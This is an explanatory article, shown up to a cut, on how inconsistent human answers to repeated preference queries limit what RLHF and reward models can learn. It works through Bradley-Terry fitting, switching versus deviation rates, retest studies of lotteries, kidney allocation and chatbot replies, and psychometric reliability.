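# How inconsistent human preference answers limit what alignment by query can learn

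## How preferences are learned from questions

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Many alignment methods learn people's preferences by asking them questions, called queries. A person picks the better of two options, an algorithm fits a numerical model of the person's preferences to many such answers, and developers use that model to train or steer an AI system. This works to the extent that the answers reflect stable preferences, which they often do only partly. People sometimes answer the same question differently the second time, which limits what an algorithm can learn from queries, however well it chooses them.

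In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training language models, Lambert shows how two chatbots responded in February 2025 to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A rhymes neatly and ends with an ocean in the fish's heart. Poem B is looser, with a joke about three-second memory and some hope of fresh flakes. Nobody can mark either poem right or wrong, so a developer who wants better poems has to ask people which one they like. This takes people little effort, since judging a poem is much easier than writing one.

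### The query loop

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, write the procedure down as a short algorithm. They had in mind questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, but the steps are the same for poems:

1. Choose a pair of options, say poems A and B.
2. Ask the person, and add the answer to the record.
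3. Find the utility estimate that best fits the whole record so far.
4. Choose the next pair, and go round again until the budget of questions runs out.

In this setup, a utility is a number assigned to each option so that a person prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. Using the term doesn't assume utilitarian ethics, since someone who would put violent criminals at the back of the kidney queue also has a utility function in this sense.

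Step 3 is useful mainly because it teaches the algorithm about options other than A and B. It can do this because utility depends on features of the options. For kidney patients, these might be years on the waiting list or number of dependents. For poems, a neural network works out its own features from the text. A vote for the rhyming goldfish poem therefore also changes the estimated utility of other rhyming poems.

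The simplest way to choose a pair is at random. Active query selection instead uses earlier answers to choose each question, so that learning is faster. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind apply it to language models in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their language model writes sixteen responses to each prompt. A hundred slightly different versions of the utility estimate each predict the winner of every pair, and the algorithm queries the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water is positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" against "Neutral." Combined with continual updating of the models, this method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance of a conventional pipeline with 200,000.

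### The Bradley-Terry model

If people always chose the option with the higher utility, each answer would settle the order of two options for good. They don't, so step 3 needs a rule that connects utilities to probabilities. Nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Writing u(A) and u(B) for the two utilities:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

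Suppose poem A has utility 1.5 and poem B has 0.5. The difference is 1, which the formula converts to a 73% chance of A being preferred. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. Only the difference matters, so utilities of 101.5 and 100.5 also give 73%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

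Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to find the utilities that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. In practice, the algorithm does this by minimising a penalty, which for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, a vote for A adds a penalty of 0.31 and a vote for B adds 1.31, so a vote for B moves the estimates closer together much more than a vote for A moves them apart.

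If a person sees the goldfish pair ten times and picks A nine times, the best-fitting difference is the logarithm of 9 to 1 odds, about 2.2. If she picks A all ten times, the best-fitting difference is infinite, because her answers show the order of the poems but put no upper limit on the gap between them. Real systems avoid the infinity by penalising large numbers and using evidence from other pairs. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from the frequency of contrary answers, so it depends on people being somewhat inconsistent.

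The model also implies that the probability of a contrary answer approaches zero as the gap between options grows. Christiano and colleagues expected real people to sometimes press the wrong button however large the gap, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers completely at random. This caps the probability of choosing the better option at 95%.

### Reward models and RLHF

A reward model is trained on people's answers to predict which AI output they would prefer. For chatbots, it is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences, which is equivalent to fitting a Bradley-Terry model. The textbook concludes that a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. Developers have to judge a reward model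 by how well it predicts new comparisons and by what happens when they use it to train another model.

Developers mostly use the reward model to train the chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that this often runs for thousands or millions of batches. The person who compared the goldfish poems is no longer involved by then, and any mistake in what the reward model learned from her answers affects every batch.

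The modern form of the method dates from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who trained simulated robots and Atari players. Contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per answer. They could choose one clip, call the two equal, or say they couldn't compare them, and the researchers excluded the pairs that couldn't be compared. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kaplan and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), describes a version for chat assistants in which new human answers updated the models every week. Asghari and colleagues can update their models after every 64 answers.

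Alignment training no longer relies on RLHF alone. Anthropic reported in 2026 that standard chat-based RLHF data made up the vast majority of the data used to train Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless. It said this had been enough for chat but fell short once models began acting as agents with tools.

In the DeepMind experiments, a simulator answered the queries instead of a person. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, scored both responses, and the program then drew an answer at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. This matters for inconsistency because the simulated answers vary by chance in exactly the form that the learning algorithm assumes, while people's answers also vary in other ways.

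### Four kinds of inconsistency

The usual justification for representing preferences as a single number is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. It requires preferences to obey a few axioms, and Lambert thinks essentially none of them hold in RLHF. "Inconsistent" is a loose term for these failures, covering at least four problems that cause different kinds of damage.

The simplest kind of inconsistency is giving different answers to the same question. For example, a person shown the same two poems in the same layout might pick A on Monday and B on Thursday. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this. Researchers disagree about whether such changes come from mistakes or from preferences that actually fluctuate, but in either case the majority answer usually stabilizes with enough repetitions.

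Answers can also shift with order or format. Suppose a woman finds two poems equally good but favors whichever is on the left, as if it had 0.4 extra utility. She will pick the left-hand poem 60% of the time. A developer who always puts poem A on the left will record a preference for A that doesn't exist, and more answers will only make the developer surer of it. Swapping the sides at random brings A back to 50%, but makes her look noisier than she is. The answer scale matters too. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that allows a tie with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, which had no midpoint and so forced even an undecided person to lean one way.

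A cycle requires at least three poems, as when someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No numbers u(A), u(B) and u(C) can reproduce all three choices, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself. We can infer little from one cycle, though, because someone who finds all three poems equally good and picks at random will produce one a quarter of the time. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

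Sometimes people change their minds and don't change back. Two records of ten answers, AAAAABBBBB and ABBABAABAB, both contain five votes for each poem, so a model that ignores when the answers were given will treat them as the same evidence. But the first looks like someone who came to prefer B, and the second like someone who can't decide. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied choices between kidney patients over several sessions. They argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection or new values, but ignore one that comes from tiredness or inattention. They concede that choices alone are poor evidence of which kind of change occurred.

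Most preference data can't show whether a person's answers are consistent, because nobody is asked the same question twice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) criticize surveys of moral preferences for AI for this, since researchers almost always run them only once per person.

### Switching rate and deviation rate

Studies that do repeat questions report their results in two different units. The switching rate is the share of questions that people answer differently on two occasions. The deviation rate is the share of a person's answers to one repeated question that depart from that person's majority answer. Someone who sees the goldfish pair ten times and picks A eight times has a deviation rate of 20%. (Boerstler and colleagues would call this person 80% stable.)

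The switching rate follows from the deviation rate. Suppose a person gives their majority answer with probability p, independently each time. Two answers differ if the majority answer comes first and the other second, or the reverse. Each order has probability p(1 − p), so the switching rate is 2p(1 − p). For a deviation rate of 10%, p is 0.9, and the switching rate is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

| Deviation rate | Switching rate |
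|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% |

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, use the same equation in reverse to estimate the error rate in choices between gambles. If people change 32% of their choices when a problem is presented a second time, the underlying error rate is 20%.

At low rates, the switching rate is nearly double the deviation rate, and the two are easy to confuse. Boerstler and colleagues write that participants changed their responses to controversial kidney questions around 10–18% of the time. By their own definition, this is a deviation rate, which the formula converts to a switching rate of roughly 18–30%. Keswani and colleagues (2025) also use similar wording for a deviation rate.

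The conversion is approximate for group averages. If half the people never deviate and the other half deviate 20% of the time, the average deviation rate is 10%, but the average switching rate is 16%, lower than the formula's 18%. Estimating each person's majority answer from the same few answers causes an error in the other direction. If a person flips a fair coin ten times, on average about 38% of the flips will differ from the majority, although the true rate is 50%.

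Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the statistical information in one comparison under the Bradley-Terry model as p(1 − p), which is half the switching rate and is highest when either option is equally likely to be chosen. If the model is right, the comparisons that carry the most information about the gap between two options are the ones people answer least consistently.

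All this assumes that p is constant and that each answer is independent of the last. Answers are not independent if people remember and repeat earlier ones. If someone recognises the goldfish poems half the time and then repeats her earlier answer, her switching rate falls from 18% to 9%, and she looks more consistent than she is. The kidney studies shuffle the patients' positions and the order of their features to make recognition less likely.

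The formula also fails when preferences drift during a study. Birnbaum and Bahra describe a hypothetical participant, Joe, who answers two versions of the same problem in each of 20 blocks, where one gamble is plainly better than the other. Joe picks the worse gamble in 12 of 40 choices (30%), so the formula predicts that his two answers will differ in 42% of blocks, but they differ in only 20%. He picks the better gamble both times in twelve blocks and the worse one both times in four. This suggests that his preference changed during the study, perhaps because he learned to spot the better gamble, but stayed fairly steady within each block. Comparing his early answers with his late ones could instead show more switching than the formula predicts.

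How often this happens depends on the setting. Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, had 204 people choose between 100 pairs of lotteries, twelve of which came up twice, fifty choices apart. Whether someone had just made a risky or a safe choice had no detectable effect on their next choice, and willingness to take risks didn't drift between the two halves of the experiment. But Wilcox had to assume, and so didn't show, that people carried no memory across the fifty choices. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, found that repetition makes people's choices more consistent, in which case p rises as the questioning goes on.

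## How often people change their answer to a repeated question

People who are asked to make the same choice twice change their answer from about 1% to about 40% of the time. Most of that variation seems to come from how hard the options are to tell apart. The subject of the choice, such as money, kidney patients or chatbot replies, probably matters less, though the evidence comes from separate studies with different people.

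### Choices between lotteries

Economists have repeated questions about gambles since at least 1951. A person might choose between a 25% chance of €84 and a 55% chance of €36, answer some other questions, and then meet the same pair again. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) reports that switching rates of 15–30% are common. It cites seven experiments: Mosteller and Nogee (1951), Luce (1962), Camerer (1989), Starmer and Sugden (1989), Hey and Orme (1994), Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), and Loomes and Sugden (1998). By the conversion formula, people in these experiments departed from their own majority answer about 8–18% of the time.

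The repeats came a short time apart, so people had little chance to learn anything or revise their values in between. Some may have remembered a pair and repeated their earlier answer, in which case the true rates of change are higher. But most of these figures probably describe early answers, and Spicer and colleagues found that choices become more consistent with repetition.

Loomes and Sugden had 92 people choose between two lotteries in each of 45 pairs, and then do it again. In 40 of the pairs, neither lottery was better in every respect, and people changed their answer in 676 of 3,680 cases, or 18.4%. In the other five, one lottery was clearly better, usually because its chance of the best prize was five percentage points higher and its chance of the worst prize was five points lower. People picked the worse lottery in only 13 of 920 answers, so they changed their answer in at most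 13 of 460 cases, or 2.8%.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the 18.4%, because careless people would get the obvious questions wrong too. If people answered completely at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, they would give wrong answers 5% of the time on the five obvious pairs, which is more than three times the rate Loomes and Sugden found.

### Choices between kidney patients

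Some people also change their answers when the question is about life and death rather than money. In an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, which Boerstler and colleagues cite, 8–20% of participants reversed their view on dilemmas like the trolley problem. Those dilemmas are choices between acting and doing nothing, while surveys for AI systems usually compare two actions, so Boerstler and colleagues tested choices between kidney patients instead.

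Two studies each ran ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients per session. Six of the 60 pairs appeared in every session. The smaller study described patients by four features, and its analysis covered the 19 people who answered at least half the questions. The larger study used five features and showed each repeated pair twice per session. It ended with 52 people, some of whom answered the same question twenty times.

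Three of the six repeated pairs were meant to be lopsided. In one of them, patient A would gain 20 years of life, had two elderly dependents, had waited five years and was of normal weight. Patient B would gain five years, had no dependents, had waited three years and was overweight. B's only advantage was being able to work 40 hours a week instead of 30. People gave their majority answer to this question 99% of the time.

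Another pair was much closer. Patient A would gain 25 years to B's 20 and had two dependents to B's one, but B had waited seven years to A's five and could work 30 hours a week to A's ten. The average deviation rate for this pair was 14.2%. The other two close pairs in the larger study had rates of 13.6% and 12.1%. Only one of the three supposedly controversial pairs in the smaller study divided people, and its rate was 10.3%. These figures are a little lower than the 10–18% in the paper's abstract.

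People varied widely around these averages. On the close pairs, some participants never changed their answer and others split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six repeated questions. Slips of the finger that people noticed can't explain much of this. Participants in the larger study were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time.

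Keswani and colleagues ran a similar study with many more people. Of 1,227 participants who passed all attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Each session again had 60 pairs of patients, now described by eight features, and six pairs were again repeated, twice per session.

The researchers varied the difficulty of these six by changing how many features pulled in opposite directions:

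- In two pairs, one feature favored one patient and the other seven favored the other.
- In two pairs, two features favored each patient and the remaining four were equal. For example, one patient had no criminal record and didn't drink, while the other had three children and a healthier weight.
- In two pairs, four features favored each patient.

Average deviation rates ranged from 6% to 20%, and people were clearly more consistent on the two lopsided pairs than on the other four. The sample is large enough that this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. We can be less sure that the rates would hold for people in general, because two thirds of the eligible participants did not complete three sessions, and those who did may have been more conscientious. The participants in all these studies were also laypeople making hypothetical choices. Doctors or kidney patients might change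 their answers less often, or on different questions.

### Judgments of AI outputs

There is much less evidence about the judgments used to train reward models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the most widely used RLHF datasets.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a small exception. It studied whether people like chatbots to use stored memories about them. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two new replies to each, only one of which drew on the person's stored memories. For example, someone with a presentation due the next day preferred a generic work schedule to one built around their most productive time of day. Participants chose from five answers, ranging from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

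Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same reply in 51 cases (68%). They did so in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when their first answer had been "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) when it had been "slightly better".

These two groups add up to all 75 comparisons, so none of the repeated pairs was a tie the first time. Moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as not picking the same side, so the 32% that changed is an upper limit on outright reversals. Some people may only have softened a weak opinion.

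With 75 comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The true margin is wider because only ten people gave those 75 answers, so one unusually inconsistent participant could change the total. The difference between strong and weak preferences is even less certain, since a 15-point gap between groups of 46 and 29 could easily arise by chance. The researchers still relied on this difference when they tested their reward model only on the 291 clear preferences among 821 usable judgments. That was probably sensible, but mainly because other studies suggest the same difference.

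Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies out of 100. They found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores were at least 15 points apart. The median person's scores differed by that much on 56% of their own near-duplicates. Both figures can be right only if some people rated many near-duplicates and scored them consistently, so the 20% may understate how inconsistent the typical participant was. Small differences between the exchanges could also have justified some of the changes in score.

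In 44 of the 136 cases, the exchanges matched exactly. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected these 44 cases because their scores were inconsistent, so we can't use them to estimate how often people change their scores.

In another retest, reported in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a single annotator rated some images again after six months. The agreement score between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Most changed ratings moved by one level. From the cases they inspected, the researchers concluded that the annotator had become more critical of errors in how the images represented people. If so, the later ratings should not be treated as noisy copies of the earlier ones.

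Language researchers have rarely measured how often people change their answer to a repeated question. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the field's main archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that report how well annotators agree with themselves. Many of the others had no reason to report it, but more than half of the 56 dealt with a single topic, machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough information to work out the time between the first and second answers, and most of the rest repeated questions within the same session, when people might still remember their answers.

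*Consistency is Key* also reports a retest in which sixteen people labelled 200 short texts, then labelled them again two weeks later. Depending on the text, they judged whether it was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, whether one sentence followed from another, or whether a phrase referred to something. These questions are supposed to have correct answers, or at least official guidelines, so the labels aren't preferences. Even so, people agreed with their own earlier labels only 74% of the time, and with each other 67% of the time.

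The figure of a quarter is probably too high for ordinary texts, because the researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about. But it shows that people change their answers on matters of fact too, not only on matters of taste.

Newer datasets may make such retests less rare. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset about what a household robot should do in social situations, has every participant answer the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice. Comparing the two sets of answers gives an estimate of how much of the disagreement between two people comes from each person's own inconsistency.

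### The figures on one scale

The lottery, chatbot and labelling studies compare pairs of answers, so their results are already switching rates. The kidney studies report deviation rates, which need converting. The simple conversion formula needs an extra term to allow for differences between people. If m is the average deviation rate and s is its standard deviation across people, a better estimate is:

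switching rate = 2 × (m(1 − m) − s²)

For the closest pair in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, m is 0.142 and s is 0.141, which gives 20%, compared with 24% from the simple formula. Taking each person's majority answer from at most twenty answers has the opposite effect, of about one percentage point.

The table uses the simple formula for Keswani and colleagues' data. Some of their participants answered each repeated question only six times, which makes them look steadier than they are. If their participants varied about as much as Boerstler and colleagues' did, this bias should roughly cancel the error from leaving out the extra term.

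| Study | Questions | People | Time between answers | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loomes and Sugden | Lotteries, one plainly better | 92 | Short | At most 2.8% |
| Loomes and Sugden | Lotteries, neither plainly better | 92 | Short | 18% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Kidney patients, lopsided pairs | 19 and 52 | Up to two weeks | 1–2% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Kidney patients, close pairs (larger study) | 52 | Up to two weeks | 17–20% |
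| Keswani and colleagues | Kidney patients, lopsided to close | 404 | Up to two weeks | 11–32% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Chatbot replies, first answer "much better" | 10 | Three days | 26% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Chatbot replies, first answer "slightly better" | 10 | Three days | 41% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Labels for disputed texts | 16 | Two weeks | 26% |

Someone who answers a two-option question by flipping a coin has a switching rate of 50%. When people choose between closely matched kidney patients, their switching rate is closer to 50% than to 0% in some cases and far below 50% in others.

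The table doesn't show that people are less sure about chatbot replies than about which patient should get a kidney, because each team chose its own questions. Nobody knows how a typical pair of chatbot replies compares in difficulty with a typical pair of patients. The chatbot study selected pairs whose contents differed substantially, which may have made them easier to judge than the near-identical replies that a language model often produces.

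The effect of time is also hard to judge from the table because the lottery studies had short gaps and the others had long ones. Two papers reviewed in *Consistency is Key* varied the gap directly, one using intervals of a week, two weeks and a month, and the other using intervals from a few minutes to a few days. Both found that people became less consistent as the gap grew. A retest within one session therefore probably overstates the stability of answers that a developer will use months later.

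### Close calls change most

Boerstler and colleagues checked whether the number of differing features explained why people were less consistent on close pairs than on lopsided ones. The lopsided pair described earlier and all three close pairs differed in all five features, but the deviation rate was 1% for the lopsided pair and 12–14% for the close pairs. So considering five differences at once isn't enough to make people inconsistent; some of the differences also have to favor one option and some the other.

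A pair of patients that was nearly even for one participant could be easy for another who cared mostly about waiting time, so the researchers measured closeness separately for each person. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices to get a weight for each feature, then added up each patient's weighted features and took the difference between the two totals. On the close pairs, people with a larger difference gave more stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43.

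Keswani and colleagues found the same relationship in their larger sample, but some of the correlation may come from people who answer erratically on every question. Such a person gets small fitted weights on everything, which makes all questions look close for that person. Boerstler and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall size. The comparison of lopsided and close pairs avoids it altogether, because the same people answered both.

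Response times fit this explanation too. On the three close pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people took 9–10 seconds on average when they gave their usual answer and 11–14 seconds when they departed from it. If rushing had caused the departures, those answers would probably have been faster.

Judgments about AI outputs can be very steady when the question is easy. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of chatbot responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Over two rounds, they gave identical pairs the top score in 31 of 32 cases.

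Two options can be close in value and still be easy to choose between. In Loomes and Sugden's five obvious pairs, the expected winnings of the two lotteries mostly differed by less than in the other 40 pairs. Yet people almost never chose the worse lottery, because they could see at a glance that it was worse. In the other pairs, they had to weigh a bigger prize against better odds, and they sometimes changed their answer.

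This is a problem for the Bradley-Terry model, which infers the size of a preference from how rarely people contradict it. Wrong answers on 1.4% of choices imply a utility difference of about 4.2. The 18.4% switching rate on the other pairs corresponds to a deviation rate of about 10%, which implies a difference of about 2.2. The model would therefore estimate that people care roughly twice as much about a slightly better chance of a prize as about the larger tradeoffs. A reward model could make the same error with two chatbot replies that are identical except for a typo, because nearly everyone will pick the one without the typo even if they don't care about it much.

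Expert judgment hasn't been much help to developers who want to know in advance which questions people will answer inconsistently. For *Consistency is Key*, two researchers labelled the texts as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, but they barely agreed on the labels, and the labels didn't predict how consistently people had answered.

Disagreement between people is a better clue to which answers will change. In both kidney studies, individuals changed their answers on the same pairs that divided the participants. Similarly, about half of the texts in *Consistency is Key* had low agreement between annotators, and on most of those, individual annotators also answered inconsistently. But about 15% of all the texts combined low agreement between annotators with high consistency within them, as we would expect from a sincere difference of opinion. A developer who discards every disputed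 question to reduce noise would lose these texts too.

### Models fitted to unstable answers

Repeated questions cover only a few pairs, so the kidney researchers also looked for changes in the overall pattern of a person's choices. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs, and corrected the share of matching predictions for luck:

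model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models match on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.6. Scores fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. People who changed their answers to repeated questions tended to have unstable models, with a much stronger correlation of 0.65.

Low model stability doesn't necessarily mean that someone's values changed. Sixty answers are a small sample, so two models fitted to different sets of 60 will disagree somewhat even if the person answers consistently. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating participants who followed a fixed rule without error. In their larger study, models fitted to different sessions agreed on 89% of pairs for these simulated participants and 80% for real ones, without correcting for chance. So more than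 half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would have appeared even if that person had been perfectly consistent.

Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only slightly less often than single-session models of the same person. This small gap probably understates how much more people resemble their past selves than strangers, because the models of different people used answers from all ten sessions and so had less random error than the single-session models.

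Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on both kinds of stability, which put 147 people in the group stable on both and 153 in the group unstable on both. They trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. A GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of 5 points but was less accurate for every group.

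Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse with time. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. Random noise at a constant level wouldn't produce this trend, so some of these people's preferences, or their ways of answering, were probably changing gradually.

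The 16-point gap is harder to interpret because the test answers are noisy too. If someone departs from their majority answer 20% of the time on a certain kind of question, a model that predicted all their majority answers correctly would still be wrong on 20% of those questions. Some of the extra error therefore comes from the test answers rather than from what the model failed to learn. Scoring predictions against majority answers would separate these two sources of error, but that requires asking each test question several times.

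*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of clear preferences correctly, and describes this as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people agreed with themselves. The model may have more room to improve than this comparison suggests, because self-agreement compares two noisy answers, while a prediction is checked against only one. If people give their majority answer 85% of the time, two of their answers to the same question agree about 74% of the time, but a perfect predictor would be right 85% of the time.

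The limit could also be lower. If people answered about half of the questions with complete consistency and the other half by coin flip, they would again agree with themselves 74% of the time, but no predictor could do better than 74%. The model could therefore improve by anywhere from one to twelve points, depending on which case is closer to the truth. Asking each question twice can't distinguish the two cases, but asking some of them five or ten times could, because the coin-flip questions would then stand out from the rest.

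## How reliably answers measure a person

A switching rate measures how consistently people answer a particular question. A developer who wants a separate model of each user also needs answers that distinguish one user from another. Psychologists measure this with a reliability coefficient, which can be low even when people answer consistently, or fairly high when they don't.

### True scores and error

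Reliability comes from classical test theory, which treats any score as the sum of two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a person would get over many repetitions of the same test, and the error is whatever made this occasion different. Reliability is the share of the variance between people's scores that comes from their true scores:

reliability = true-score variance / (true-score variance + error variance)

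Suppose people make 20 choices between a safe and a risky lottery, and their score is the number of risky choices. If true scores have a standard deviation of 3 and errors have a standard deviation of 2, reliability is 9 / (9 + 4) = 0.69. This is also the correlation we would expect between scores from two sittings, so researchers often call it test-retest reliability. If people with more similar attitudes take the same test, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 1, reliability falls to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20, even though the errors are as large as before.

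Krajcsi (2026) writes in *Reliability and statistical power* that people often confuse the size of the error with this ratio because the same word is used for both. University students, for example, are more alike than people their age in general, so a test with the same amount of error is less reliable for students.

For a question with two options, a simple formula connects reliability to the switching rate:

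reliability of one answer = 1 − switching rate / disagreement rate

The disagreement rate is the chance that two people picked at random give different answers. Here is how the formula works for three imaginary groups comparing poems A and B:

| Group | Switching rate | Disagreement rate | Reliability of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 90% of the time | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| Half pick A 90% of the time, half pick B 90% of the time | 18% | 50% | 0.64 |
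| Half pick A 80% of the time, half pick B 80% of the time | 32% | 50% | 0.36 |

The first two groups are equally consistent, but answers distinguish one person from another only in the second. The third group switches answers much more often than the first but has higher reliability. The lopsided kidney question that people answered the same way 99% of the time probably resembles the first group. If nearly everyone favored the same patient, the answers had almost no reliability. In the retest of disputed text labels, people disagreed with themselves 26% of the time and with each other 33% of the time, which gives a reliability of about 0.2.

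Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, found low reliability in several laboratory tasks that almost always produce the expected result. In the flanker task, people press a key to show which way an arrow points, and they are slower when the surrounding arrows point the other way. The researchers tested students twice, three weeks apart. In their first study, the measure of this slowdown had a typical error of 15 milliseconds and a reliability of 0.40. Plain reaction time, when all the arrows matched, had a larger error of 24 milliseconds but a reliability of 0.74. Ignoring any overall shift between sessions, these figures imply that people's true reaction times had a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds, while their true slowdowns had one of only about 12. The effect is easy to replicate because nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount, but that similarity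 also makes it hard to tell people apart.

The same distinction applies to reward models. If everyone picks the rhyming goldfish poem 90% of the time, a single reward model for all users can learn this preference very well. But a developer who wants to personalise the chatbot can't learn how users differ from those answers. Better questions might help, since *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that redesigned versions of tasks like the flanker task measured individuals reliably in under 100 trials.

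### Self-reports and choices about risk

The largest body of evidence on how well choices measure people concerns risk. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents in long-running surveys. Propensity measures record how willing people say they are to take risks, frequency measures record how often they say they do risky things such as smoking, and behavioral measures record their choices between options with uncertain payoffs.

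In a model that separates random error from gradual change over the years, average reliability was 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioral measures. The last figure has an uncertainty range of 0.17 to 0.34, so the gap between behavioral measures and self-reports is very unlikely to be due to chance. Frequency measures varied most by topic, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical behavior.

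Most of the propensity measures consist of one question, while most of the behavioral measures combine many choices. More questions usually make a measure more reliable, so the behavioral measures should have been more reliable. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that people answer a general question about risk by drawing on many remembered episodes, so a single answer is already something like an average. Choice tasks may also depend on skill with numbers, or be so tightly structured that personal tendencies have little effect on the choices. But a self-report could also be reliable because someone has a stable but inaccurate picture of herself.

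People answer an RLHF query by making a choice, so it resembles the behavioral measures more than the self-reports, but its reliability may not be 0.25. People may differ more in their taste for chatbot replies than in their choices between lotteries, or less, and most preference datasets don't contain the data needed to compare the two.

### What unreliability does to correlations

Error in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else. Spearman worked out by how much in the early twentieth century:

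observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Suppose a developer uses lottery choices to predict how much risk people would accept in a pension. If the choices have a reliability of 0.25, their correlation with the pension outcome can be at most √0.25 = 0.5, even if the same attitude drives both and the developer measures the outcome perfectly. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so the choices could account for at most a quarter of the differences between people. If the outcome is another choice task with a reliability of 0.25, the maximum correlation falls to 0.25. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that poor reliability also makes differences between groups look smaller, so an unreliable set of questions could hide a real difference between, say, older and younger users.

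In Bagaïni and colleagues' data, pairs of risk preference measures had an average correlation of 0.17. Propensity measures correlated 0.41 with each other and behavioral measures (choice tasks) correlated 0.20, while correlations between different types were around 0.1 or lower. Dividing each correlation by the maximum that the measures' reliability allows gives a rough estimate of what it would be without noise. The correlation between choice tasks rises from 0.20 to 0.80, so they could be measuring nearly the same thing unreliably. The correlation between self-reports and choice tasks rises only from 0.1 to about 0.26, so they seem to measure mostly different things.

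The first of those conclusions is shaky. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking in a single day and found an average correlation of 0.08 between behavioral measures. If those tasks also had a reliability of 0.25, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to 0.32. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. The second conclusion holds up better, since Frey and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between self-reports and choices.

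### Averaging over several raters

Averaging more answers reduces error. If one answer has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k answers:

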